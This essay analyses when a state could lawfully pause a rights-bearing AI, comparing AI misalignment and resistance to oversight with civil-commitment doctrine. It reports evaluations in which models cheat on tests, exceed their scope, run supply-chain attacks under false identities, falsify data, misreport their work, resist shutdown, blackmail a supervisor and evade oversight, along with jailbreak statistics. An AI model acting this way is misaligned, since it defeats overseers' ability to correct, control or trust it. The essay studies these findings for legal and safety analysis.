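The risk that people will trick the AI is a better reason to pause the AI itself. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around its rules on cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would have about an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once. This only illustrates how a small weakness can matter, because real attempts are not independent and other safeguards may catch the attacker.

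Suppose strangers could regularly trick a rights-bearing AI into attacking hospitals, and neither a license nor monitoring stopped them. A board would have good grounds to pause the AI until engineers fixed this weakness, even if the AI hated what it was doing. The weakness would be the qualifying condition, because an equally capable AI without it would not pose this danger.

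## Misalignment as the condition

A misaligned AI is dangerous because its own goals or dispositions depart from those its developers or the law intend. An AI that strangers can trick into attacking a hospital, by contrast, may have no wish to harm anyone. People who worry about AI would probably name misalignment first as the reason for a pause. But the word covers two problems, which *Crane* treats very differently in people.

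### Bad goals and impaired control

Suppose a hospital uses an AI to keep its accounts. The AI wants more computing power for itself, so it diverts small payments to a cloud provider, stopping when an audit is near. This AI has bad goals and pursues them competently.

Another hospital's accounting AI is told to stay out of patients' medical files. It can state the rule, agrees with the reason for it and writes it into its own plan. It still opens the files in about a third of its runs, even when doing so means the hospital will throw out all its work. This AI has impaired control. A board would have to establish four things to find that condition.

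1. The AI understands the limit.
2. It accepts the limit, which shows in what it plans and does as well as in what it says.
3. It fails to keep to the limit.
4. Clear instructions and changed incentives do little to reduce the failure.

The embezzling AI resembles the typical recidivist. If it diverted the money only because it falsely believed the accounts were a training exercise, it would be closer to Justice Scalia's deluded man with a will of steel. The AI that opens the files comes closest to Hendricks, who said he hoped not to offend again but could not control the urge.

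### Abnormal compared with what

Kansas law requires an abnormality but does not define what is normal. This hardly mattered in Hendricks's case, because most adults have no sexual interest in children. A trained system has no obvious baseline, and a legislature could choose among at least three.

Engineers usually judge whether an AI is misaligned by its designer's intent. This works badly as a legal standard. It would treat an AI that a fraud ring built to empty pension accounts as normal, because the AI does what its designers intended. It would also treat an AI as abnormal for refusing its developer's order to falsify safety data, so the developer could ask the state to pause it. And it may be unclear who the designer is when one company trains a model and a customer trains it further.

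The law is a better guide to how an AI should behave, and it gives the right answer in both of those cases. But every criminal breaks the law, so if that were enough to make an AI abnormal, the condition would be another name for criminality. Michael McGee said the same about his diagnosis of antisocial features.

*Crane* compares an offender with the ordinary repeat offender, and the closest equivalent for an AI is a comparison with other models. But some rule-breaking is ordinary among AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models hacking tasks in which they must find a string of characters hidden in a simulated network without going outside a defined scope. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat some of the time. By this comparison, an AI that sometimes cheats is no more unusual among models than a person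 with antisocial personality disorder is among prisoners.

Only the degree of misalignment could then be abnormal, and the average degree changes over time. An AI that broke its limits in 5 percent of runs might be ordinary one year and far from average the next, without having changed, because developers had improved the other models. The most workable standard would use the law to define what the AI should do, and a comparison with other models to judge whether its failure to do it is unusual.

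### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, showed how easily a bad disposition can appear without anyone intending it. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not warn the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans or recommending something dangerous to a person who was bored. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The version published in *Nature* in 2026 reports rates as high as 50 percent in some models.

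They also trained another copy on the same insecure code, but in these examples the user asked for it for a computer security class. That copy did not become broadly misaligned, so the code alone did not cause the change. The misaligned model seems to have picked up something about the kind of assistant who would secretly harm a user.

Researchers have since looked for this change inside the models by studying features, which are patterns of internal activity that they can link to a recognizable theme. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified features that resemble a persona, or character. Strengthening one made a model misaligned, and weakening it reduced the misalignment. A few hundred examples of good behavior were also enough to restore a misaligned model.

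*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that training on bad examples produced misaligned answers at rates between 16.67 and 35 percent, depending on the model and the subject, while training on good examples rarely produced any. In every model, features connected with manipulation, mockery, roleplay and requests to get around restrictions became stronger. Features connected with refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant became weaker. Most of the features with the largest changes had no apparent connection with alignment, so the researchers picked this pattern out of many seemingly unrelated changes.

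This work suggests an answer to the circularity objection. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found the relevant internal structure before anyone had made a misaligned version of the model. If an examiner could find an active harmful persona in an AI that had done no harm, the evidence of the condition would not depend on the AI's record.

But if the structure exists beforehand, well-behaved models have it too, so its presence alone doesn't make a model abnormal. An examiner would have to show how strongly it was shaping a particular AI's behavior. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment was broad but uneven across questions. Internal activity recorded before the narrow training could predict how well aligned a model's answers to particular questions would be afterward. That looks a little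 like a predisposition and could help an examiner identify vulnerable AIs, but a vulnerable AI may never become misaligned.

Emergent misalignment is closer to bad goals than to impaired control, since nothing suggests that these models accept a limit and then fail to stay within it. But it is limited evidence even of bad goals, because a model that gives villainous answers to one question in five is not carrying out a plan, and the embezzling AI would have to be far more consistent.

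### Whether bad goals are enough

Someone who wants to pause AIs for having bad goals could argue like this.

1. Training gave the AI its goals, and it did not choose them.
2. The goals explain why the AI is dangerous.
3. Other AIs can be equally dangerous without such goals, for example because strangers can trick them.
4. Bad goals therefore narrow the class and explain the danger, which is what a qualifying condition must do.

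The second and third premises are sound, and they make bad goals a better condition for pausing an AI than dangerous capability. The first premise adds little support, because a typical recidivist did not choose his upbringing or temperament either, and *Crane* still leaves him to the criminal law.

The conclusion also leaves out the condition's third function, which is to keep prevention separate from punishment. The embezzling AI stops when an audit is near, so a large enough chance of being caught would probably deter it altogether, and a legislature could make its thefts a crime. Pausing it instead would amount to confining it for danger and bad character, which is close to what Louisiana did to Terry Foucha. An agency could also call an AI misaligned because of its opinions. For example, a rights-bearing AI might want to abolish factory farming, a goal its developer never intended, but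 pursue it only by writing to newspapers.

An AI with certain bad goals might be indifferent to any penalty the state could realistically impose. Criminal law would then do little to deter it, and Slobogin's undeterrability standard would support a pause even if the AI had perfect control of itself. Undeterrability is a much narrower condition than misalignment. To prove it, examiners would have to change the penalties and see whether the AI's behavior changed, which is also how they would test for impaired control.

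### Models that recognize a rule and break it

METR, a research organization that tests AI models, has found it hard to keep cheating out of its measurements. In *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, one researcher ran a METR task ten times with o3, an OpenAI model. The task was to make a training script run faster. An automated judge marked all ten runs as violations, but this is a small result because the researcher had checked the judge on only a few examples.

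METR (2026) found more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR was trying to estimate the length of the tasks the model could complete half the time, measuring length by how long a human expert would need. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. When METR discarded the runs with cheating, it had no data left for several of the longest tasks.

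METR also noted that prompts and the exact wording of a task could affect how often a model cheated. If better wording greatly reduces the cheating, the model is responding to instructions, and its control is not seriously impaired. METR tested mainly for capability and did not try to settle this. OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on private information, although METR says the company's review changed none of its conclusions.

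AISI has more evidence about whether models recognize that they are breaking a rule. When it asked them afterward about their attempts to cheat, they called the conduct wrong less than half the time. Many described it as allowed, and AISI thinks some may have misunderstood the task. In those cases, a board could not show that the AI understood and accepted the limit. In other cases, a model considered in its written reasoning whether a step would be cheating, and then took it.

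Those cases come closest to impaired control, because the model clearly considered the rule. But an agent can consider a rule and then calmly break it because it prefers to, like J. L. Austin's diner who takes more than his share of the ice cream. To show impaired control, a board would need evidence that the AI kept breaking the rule even when it had strong reasons to stop.

The limit also has to be clear. AISI reviewed 122 runs of a cybersecurity test after agents had gone outside it, and found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI had meant the agents to attack only a simulated network, but gave them live internet access to download tools. According to OpenAI, nobody told them explicitly how they could and could not use that access. A security team should take such actions seriously, but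 they are weak evidence that an agent could not keep to a limit.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned update to GPT-6 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed within its scope and authorization, and with how it described its work to users. Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done.

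The same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* describes a system that could keep working without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that was unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it work through obstacles.

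These failures could come from impaired control or from eagerness. A builder who wants to finish a house on time may ignore the planning rules without any trouble controlling himself. Inaccurate reports don't prove impaired control either, because concealing a breach suggests that the agent knew the rule, and perhaps that it was managing its conduct quite well. OpenAI could properly shelve a product for any of these reasons, but a board that wanted to pause a rights-bearing AI would have to find out which one applied.

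### GPT-6 Astra and an explicit rule

AISI came closer to doing this with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. It gave the model difficult hacking tasks in a simulation, arranged so that earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on outside software in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra invented false identities to get malicious code accepted into an open-source project and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews.

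OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an AISI comparison relevant to control. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra showed the out-of-scope behavior in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 percent. When AISI rewrote the scope to rule out internet access more explicitly, the rate fell to 2 of 500, or 0.4 percent. A model with seriously impaired control should have kept attacking at roughly the old rate. Most of Astra's breaches seem to have come from treating whatever the instructions did not forbid as permitted.

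Astra's reasoning fits this account. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, it sometimes concluded that an action was out of scope but went ahead because it considered the action harmless or not explicitly forbidden. It often asked for permission first. When an automated reply told it to use its best judgment, it sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that a human probably hadn't written the reply. A person who reasons this way is looking for an excuse, as people with ordinary self-control often do.

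Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, obtained a similar result in a simulated research task. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra falsified labels in none of 20,000 runs. If the explanation had made no difference, about 34 of those runs should have contained false labels.

Neither experiment shows that Astra is safe. A system that breaks its limits in 0.4 percent of runs would do so about 4,000 times in a million runs. Such a system could be dangerous enough to need strict controls and still lack the condition that *Crane* requires before a state may commit a person.

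### Thirty breaches in a hundred runs

In a hypothetical example, two rights-bearing AIs, Alder and Birch, each do the same accounting task 100 times, starting from the same state each time. Their instructions imply, but do not state, that they should stay out of the medical files. Each AI opens the files in 30 runs. The testers then state the rule outright, and they end the run and fine the AI whenever it breaks the rule. In another 100 runs each, Alder opens the files twice and Birch 28 times.

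Alder's breaches fell by 93 percent and Birch's by 7 percent. Chance alone could easily produce Birch's drop from 30 to 28, because with samples of this size the difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

The testers made the rule clear and added a fine at the same time, so they do not know why Alder improved. If the clear rule was enough, Alder had misread its instructions. If only the fine mattered, Alder was weighing the fine against what it gained by exceeding the limit, like the typical recidivist. The testers could find out by running the task with the rule alone and with the fine alone. Either way, Alder can keep to the limit when it has a good reason to, so its control is not seriously impaired.

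Birch seems to have impaired control, because two strong reasons to stop barely affected it. But it might want the files badly enough to accept the fine every time, like the man who shoots his business partner and waits for the police. To find out which, the testers could offer it a lock that blocks access to the files. If Birch accepts the limit but has trouble keeping to it, it should turn the lock on. If it leaves the lock off and keeps opening the files, it probably has bad goals.

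Testers can put Birch in the same situation repeatedly, so the kind of ratio that Scalia mocked can be measured here. "Twenty-eight times in a hundred" is a count that a board could hear as evidence instead of guessing.

### What a failure rate measures

An AI's failure rate, like a person's, does not by itself measure how much difficulty it has controlling its behavior. An AI might open the files in 95 of 100 runs only because nobody had told it the rule. The rate that remains after testers give the clearest instructions and strongest incentives they can is more useful. That rate is 2 percent for Alder and 28 percent for Birch.

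The proportional drop can also mislead. OpenAI tested its models on office tasks with and without a written policy on when to ask the user for approval. With the policy, the overall rate of misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8 to 8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 3.4 to 3 percent for Astra. Astra's proportional drop was much smaller, yet Astra had the lower rate both with and without the policy. Astra's training may already have removed most of the failures that a written policy can prevent. Some of the remaining failures may also have been mistakes about what the user wanted, since the tasks included ambiguous instructions and resources that were easy to confuse.

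The meaning of a breach rate also depends on whether the testers repeat one task or run many different ones. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so identical starting points can lead to different results. If Birch does one task 100 times, 28 percent is its chance of a breach in that situation. If it does 100 different tasks once each, the same figure could mean that it always commits a breach on 28 of them and never on the other 72. Birch would then have a severe problem in certain situations and none elsewhere, much as a man may have little control around children and plenty at work. Repeating each task would show whether the breaches are concentrated in this way.

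Testers can report how often Birch fails and how strong its reasons to stop were. Even with a stable failure rate of 28 percent, a board would still have to decide how much failure makes the difficulty "serious", as jurors do with people. The test results would make that judgment better informed than the one in Crane's case.

### Evaluation awareness

All of this assumes that an AI behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. Recent models often recognize that they may be in a test, which is called evaluation awareness. Apollo found it in the written reasoning of 41.1 percent of Astra's samples and 27.7 percent of GPT-5.5's, with both models reasoning at the same level of effort. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6 percent. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

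The problem appears to be growing. The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, although the two models did about equally well on most alignment tests. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic and check whether models can tell them from real use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models work as research assistants in a simulated AI company. They looked for sabotage of safety research and measured how well the models could distinguish an evaluation from real use.

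Evaluation awareness could help examiners distinguish the two kinds of misalignment, bad goals and impaired control. An AI that keeps to its limits only when it suspects a test is like a man who molests children only when no police officer is near. It can evidently hold back when it sees a reason to, which suggests bad goals rather than impaired control. Examiners could compare its breaches in runs where it suspects a test with those in runs where it does not.

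The comparison works only if it is visible when a model suspects a test. OpenAI made a similar comparison using more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks. After it excluded the tasks where either model's reasoning mentioned an evaluation, Astra still received about 57 percent fewer flags for serious misbehavior than GPT-5.6 Sol. But a model can notice a test without writing that down, and OpenAI found that Astra had more control than Sol over what appeared in its reasoning.

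Awareness of being tested can also make an AI behave worse in a test than it would outside. Astra often considered the possibility that AISI's network was simulated, and sometimes it correctly identified errors in the simulation. If it attacked only when it knew the targets were fake, its attacks would be weak evidence of how it would treat real ones. AISI could not tell how much this influenced Astra. It noted that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies had wrongly concluded that parts of a real environment were simulated and then gone out of scope. An AI with that habit would be dangerous because of a false belief, and it might still have perfect control over its behavior.

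A hearing would give an AI another reason to pretend. Under Alexander and Simon's proposal, a criminal conviction could lead to deletion, so an AI with bad goals might prefer a pause and try to appear impaired, just as some defendants fake mental illness. It could imitate Birch by breaking the rule equally often whatever the penalty. METR has a related worry about models that appear to improve. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were easy to see, and wrote that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

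### Training as the source of both

Training produced Birch's honesty, its skill at accounting and its agreement with the rule, as well as its rule-breaking. Birch's defenders might say that the rule-breaking is a malfunction and not really Birch's own because training caused it, but by that reasoning Birch has no dispositions at all. The Kansas Act avoids this problem in people by covering any "congenital or acquired" condition. A board could likewise ask how an AI's disposition works now, whatever produced it.

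The origin matters more for treatment. AISI saw no clear tendency for cheating to rise or fall as models became more capable, and concluded that training methods strongly affect it. That is encouraging, because a developer can change its methods. But the experiments on insecure code show that a little training can have broad effects. Engineers who retrained Birch to leave the files alone might also change other parts of its character, and a board would have to consider this if Birch had a right to remain the same individual.

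Retraining might also fix only what the testers measure. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* calls OpenAI's results for Astra consistent with a "whack-a-mole" approach that leaves the underlying misalignment alone. Part of its evidence is the claim that minor flags were almost as common in Astra as in GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's figures do not support this, since such flags fell from 19.46 percent of the simulated coding tasks for Sol to 13.62 percent for Astra.

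OpenAI also built two of its tests after Astra's training ended. In one, a second program had just refused to let the model take an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5 percent of runs, and Astra never did. In the other, the model received a warning or was denied access while working. Sol looked for another way past it in 64 percent of runs, and Astra did in 19 percent. Both results suggest that at least some of the improvement carried over to unfamiliar situations.

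In the unfamiliar setting of AISI's simulated attacks, however, Astra did worse than Sol. An AI can evidently improve in one new situation and get worse in another. So if engineers retrained Birch and asked for its release, repeating the accounting task would prove little. The board would need to see Birch keep to limits in situations designed after the retraining.

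## A disposition to resist oversight as the condition

A disposition to resist oversight is a lasting tendency to prevent people with authority over an AI from monitoring, correcting or pausing it. Engineers can retrain an AI like Birch only if it lets them, so an AI that hid its faults, or kept people from changing it or turning it off, would be harder to deal with than one that broke a rule openly.

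AI researchers call the opposite trait corrigibility. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out an early definition by Nate Soares and colleagues, under which a corrigible agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it later. The law requires less of people. A prisoner must not break the lock on his cell but has no duty to repair it. Likewise, an AI with rights that ignored a fault in its own off-switch would not be resisting anyone, though it would fall short of corrigibility.

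An AI can also dislike a pause and still accept it. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but it drops the thing when asked. The condition depends on how the AI behaves when someone entitled to stop it tells it to stop.

### Four kinds of conduct

Imagine that a rights-bearing AI called Cedar orders drugs for a hospital, and a health agency announces that it will pause Cedar on Friday to examine it. Cedar might respond in any of these ways.

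1. **Stated disagreement.** It tells the agency that the pause is a mistake.
2. **Use of an appeal.** Its representative asks a court to cancel or shorten the pause.
3. **Open refusal of a task.** It declines to train the system that will replace it, and says so.
4. **Covert evasion.** It pretends to cooperate while secretly arranging to avoid the examination or to keep running.

Cedar should be free to disagree, since the agency could be wrong and people may criticize the courts that confine them. Alexander and Simon also want AIs to report their own dangerous goals, and an AI that expected the board to treat these reports as resistance would soon stop making them.

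The AI should be equally free to appeal, since that right would be worth little if using it counted against the AI. Under Alexander and Simon's proposal, each AI could name a representative in advance, because it would normally be unconscious during the hearing. A stubborn representative might contest every ruling for years. That would cost the government money, but it wouldn't weaken the off-switch as long as the AI stayed paused during the appeals.

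Whether Cedar may refuse a task depends on who is asking and for what. An employee who won't train her replacement may lose her job, but nobody can lock her up for it. If a witness won't answer a lawful question in court, the judge can jail her for contempt until she does. Cedar should be free to turn down ordinary work but not an examination that a court has ordered. Even if Cedar openly refuses such an examination, people remain in control, because they know about the refusal and can still pause Cedar.

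Nobody is entitled to evade lawful oversight covertly. American courts generally treat escape as a crime even if the prisoner's conviction was faulty, because he should have asked a court to release him. An AI that openly defied a shutdown would also be taking the decision away from humans. Concealment makes this worse because nobody knows there is anything to correct. Only conduct that defeats oversight, whether hidden or open, could reasonably serve as a qualifying condition.

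An AI might also resist oversight for another AI's sake. Fortune (2026) describes a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying patterns in human data or have a general aversion to harming other agents. This is especially worrying in Alexander and Simon's scheme, which relies on one AI to police the others and on a review board that includes AIs.

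### What shutdown tests have found

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, reported in 2025 that some models interfered with a shutdown to finish their work. It gave each model a series of math problems and told it partway through that asking for the next problem would shut it down. Thorstad describes a fuller study of thirteen models, in which the three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

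Telling the models to comply with a shutdown reduced the resistance rate to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of runs when Palisade added that it should comply even if this interfered with its task. Its rate fell to 2 percent only when the instruction put shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, argues that conflicting instructions explain this behavior better than a drive to survive. The models had orders to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would stop them from finishing. In a similar setup, when Gemini 2.5 Pro had no advance instruction about shutdown, it complied immediately in 7 percent of runs. It complied in 84 percent when the instructions told it to accept a shutdown, and in all 1,000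 runs when they made clear that shutdown came first. The 7 percent figure exaggerates the original problem, because the researchers counted any delay as a failure, including an attempt to save work.

They then told Gemini that someone would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. It still complied in all 1,000 runs, and o3 and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini complied in all 500 of theirs. All three models also complied every time when the shutdown came after they had finished the task. The results are reassuring, although 1,000 runs without a failure cannot rule out a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent.

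Rajamanoharan and Nanda call the remaining danger "accident risk", meaning harm that neither the user nor the model intended. One critic replied to their post that clear instructions outweigh a model's reason to avoid shutdown but do not remove it. Being turned off interferes with almost any goal, so the same reasoning could lead a more capable model to other bad conduct that nobody had thought to forbid. A defender answered that the tests showed only models trying to finish the task in front of them. Still, people on both sides attribute much of the behavior to a drive to complete tasks.

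A board would not need to settle that dispute, only to know whether an AI keeps resisting after someone with authority has made clear that it must stop. These tests give little evidence of a lasting disposition to do so. Grok 4 is the most worrying case, but its resistance almost disappeared under the strongest instruction, much as Alder's breaches did. Thorstad adds that Palisade used a single task in which continuing would have hurt nobody. An experiment with Anthropic's Claude 4 came closer to real harm, because the model blackmailed a fictional supervisor who planned to shut it down. All of these models date from 2025, so their rates are a poor guide to how current systems behave.

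### The case for the condition

Resistance would make a dangerous AI much harder to manage by anything short of a pause.

1. Milder safeguards, such as instructions, monitoring, a license or retraining, work only if the AI leaves them in place.
2. An AI disposed to resist oversight will defeat them when they get in its way.
3. Nothing milder than a pause can then reliably keep its capabilities from causing harm.
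4. An equally capable AI that accepts correction does not pose this problem.
5. The disposition therefore narrows the class of AIs that the state may pause and connects capability to harm.

The first premise is too strong. The hospital could keep Cedar off the internet and have a pharmacist sign every order, and neither measure depends on Cedar's goodwill. But a more capable AI might find ways around such barriers, so the premise becomes more plausible as the AI improves.

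The law already allows some people to be detained because they probably wouldn't comply with supervision, whether or not they can control themselves. A judge may jail a defendant before trial if no condition of release would reliably bring him back to court. Many states let health officers detain a tuberculosis patient who won't complete treatment, even though they would leave a cooperative patient at home.

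In both cases, though, the state has a separate reason to interfere. The defendant faces a criminal charge and the patient has an infection. Their resistance explains why the state confines them instead of using a milder measure. An AI that composes crossword puzzles and resists being turned off is a nuisance, but it may threaten nobody. The board would have to prove serious danger apart from the resistance, based on what the AI could do and was likely to do. It could then use the resistance to explain why milder safeguards would not contain that danger.

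An AI that can defeat every milder safeguard may be able to defeat the pause too. The board would therefore have to act on early signs, when it is most likely to be wrong.

### Resistance that takes self-control

Covert evasion requires planning, patience and a good memory for what one has told people. That self-control is almost the opposite of Hendricks's condition, since he admitted that he could not control his urges. A board that applied *Crane* strictly might therefore have to restart the AI that was best at evading oversight.

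The reasoning behind *Crane* supports a pause more than its wording does. The state leaves a typical recidivist to the criminal law partly because the police can arrest him if he offends again. Even a disciplined and clever burglar usually can't put himself beyond arrest. An AI that could keep running after the authorities had ordered it shut down might do so, and the threat of punishment would then do little to deter it.

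This resembles Slobogin's idea of undeterrability, except that the evasive AI might obey if punishment were certain, and it can make sure that punishment isn't certain. A legislature could reasonably treat the AI like an undeterrable person, since the criminal law fails to restrain either one.

The argument depends on the AI's ability to resist as well as its disposition to. An AI that often tries to evade a shutdown and always fails is no further beyond the law's reach than the burglar. The condition should therefore require a real prospect that the AI would succeed. This condition would also depart from *Crane*, and lawmakers should defend that departure openly instead of calling the resistance a disorder.

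### Resisting one's own confinement

Suppose a hospital confines a healthy man by mistake. He tries to climb out of a window, and the hospital tells the court that this proves he needs to stay. If the court accepted that argument, the hospital could justify a wrongful commitment by citing his attempt to escape it, even though healthy people try to escape too.

German law sensibly does not punish a prisoner merely for escaping, though the police still bring him back and he is responsible for anyone he hurts. An escape attempt can justify tighter security, but it does not show that the person should have been confined in the first place.

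The same rule should protect Cedar. If the agency had no good reason for Friday's pause, Cedar's attempt to avoid it could not justify it. The agency would have a stronger case if it found that Cedar had earlier hidden dangerous orders from the pharmacist who was supposed to approve them. Cedar would then have defeated a safeguard for patients when its own liberty was not at stake. Tests of whether an AI conceals dangerous work would therefore be better evidence than tests of whether it resists being turned off.

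The objection is weaker when the off-switch is the safeguard that protects people. A factory needs to be able to stop a machine at any moment, so a worker who disables the stop button endangers others even if nobody has had to press it. How much the AI stood to lose also matters. Evading a ten-minute check after receiving notice and a good reason would reveal more about Cedar's disposition than fighting a pause with no end date.

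### When a state treats dissent as illness

Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed many political dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia", a supposed form of schizophrenia that progressed so slowly that the patient could seem normal. Andrei Snezhnevsky's influential school in Moscow promoted the concept. The signs could include "reformist delusions", such as a conviction that society needed changing. A court could then send a dissident to a psychiatric hospital for no fixed term.

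The poet Natalya Gorbanevskaya joined a protest on Red Square in August 1968 against the invasion of Czechoslovakia. The authorities arrested her the following year, and a court committed her with this diagnosis. She was not released until 1972. In 1969, psychiatrists in Tashkent examined Pyotr Grigorenko, a general who had criticized the government, and found him sane. The Serbsky Institute in Moscow, which worked closely with the security services, then examined him again and declared him ill.

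An agency could abuse a condition of "resistance to oversight" in much the same way. It would write the rules an AI had to follow and then call the AI's criticism of them resistance. Calling the AI disobedient instead of sick would avoid misusing psychiatry but would not make the pause fairer.

Barring the board from using an AI's opinions and appeals as evidence would protect open protest, but a similar rule would not have fully protected Gorbanevskaya. She was also the first editor of the *Chronicle of Current Events*, an underground bulletin that recorded human rights abuses. In editing it she covertly evaded state oversight, and most people now think she was right to do so.

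Covert evasion should therefore count only if the oversight was legitimate, which requires at least that the AI had a real chance to challenge it openly before an independent body. Grigorenko's case also shows why the agency should not be able to discard a favorable examination and order another from examiners it controls.

### Refusing treatment

Courts face a smaller version of this problem when a committed man refuses treatment, as R.A.S. did in North Dakota to protest a loss of privileges. *Substantive Due Process for Sexually Dangerous Individual Classification* (2020), a case note in a psychiatric journal, reports that the state's Supreme Court ordered his release but gave no clear standard for how much evidence would have been enough.

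Edward Skorick refused treatment for much longer. *In the Interest of Edward Skorick* (Bahr, 2025) cites rulings from 2022 and 2024 in which the same court had already counted his failure to take part in treatment against him. He kept refusing even though this helped keep him confined, which is some evidence that incentives did not move him. He may, however, have had sensible reasons.

If an AI refuses retraining, a board could look at how it responds when the terms change. If the AI agrees once its representative has inspected the training data, it was bargaining, as R.A.S. was. If it openly refuses for the same reasons whatever the terms, it has made a decision. Only an AI that sincerely agrees to retraining and then keeps backing out, whatever the consequences, shows something like impaired control.

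Refusal may also be reasonable. In *Washington v. Harper* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court recognized that a prisoner has a significant interest in avoiding unwanted antipsychotic drugs, but let the state override it if he was dangerous and the treatment was medically appropriate. Retraining could change an AI's values more deeply than a drug changes a person's. Alexander and Simon would have courts apply the highest level of scrutiny to such treatment.

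Retraining an AI to stop caring how long it runs would be especially hard to justify. Thorstad describes experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained simple agents collecting coins on a grid to show no preference between shorter and longer games. He objects that such an agent chooses at random between them even when the longer game would let it do far more good. If the AI were a person, the retraining would also teach it to place little value on its own life. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, whom Alexander and Simon quote, thinks designing persons this way "arguably makes things worse, not better".

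### The off-switch game

Alexander and Simon argue that an AI would lose much less by accepting a pause, and plausibly less than by resisting it, if the law guaranteed that the pause was reversible and subject to review. They base this on a mathematical model in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016).

In the game, a robot is considering an action worth *U* to a human, where *U* may be negative. The robot can act immediately, bypassing the human's oversight, for a payoff of *U*. It can switch itself off for a payoff of 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The main result depends on three assumptions.

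1. The robot cares only about what is good for the human.
2. It is uncertain whether *U* is positive or negative.
3. The human allows the action if it is good for her and switches the robot off if it is bad.

Under these assumptions, the robot always does best by waiting. If the human switches it off, that shows the action would have been bad for her, and because the robot's only goal is her good, it has no reason to resist.

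Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, can book a hotel for Alice. He thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking at once has an expected value of 10. If he asks first, there is a 60 percent chance that she will approve, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. If Rob is more confident and puts the range at −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5.

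That small advantage disappears if Alice makes mistakes. If she is equally likely to be wrong whatever the hotel is worth, the confident Rob should book without asking when her error rate is above about 1.2 percent. The uncertain Rob should keep asking unless it is above about 31 percent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point with the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off-switch.

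Later work has found more exceptions. Neth shows that an AI might not value what it could learn by asking, for example if it gives extra weight to the worst outcome. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that an AI with private information may have reason to disable its off-switch even if the human is perfectly rational. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, model a human with limited rationality and find that the AI leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

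### Whether a guaranteed pause would reduce resistance

Alexander and Simon say that a system's willingness to be switched off in the game depends on "the expected disutility to it of being switched off". This misreads the model, in which the robot has no stake of its own and the payoff of 0 for being off goes to the human. A promise to preserve the robot's weights would reduce a disutility that the game does not include.

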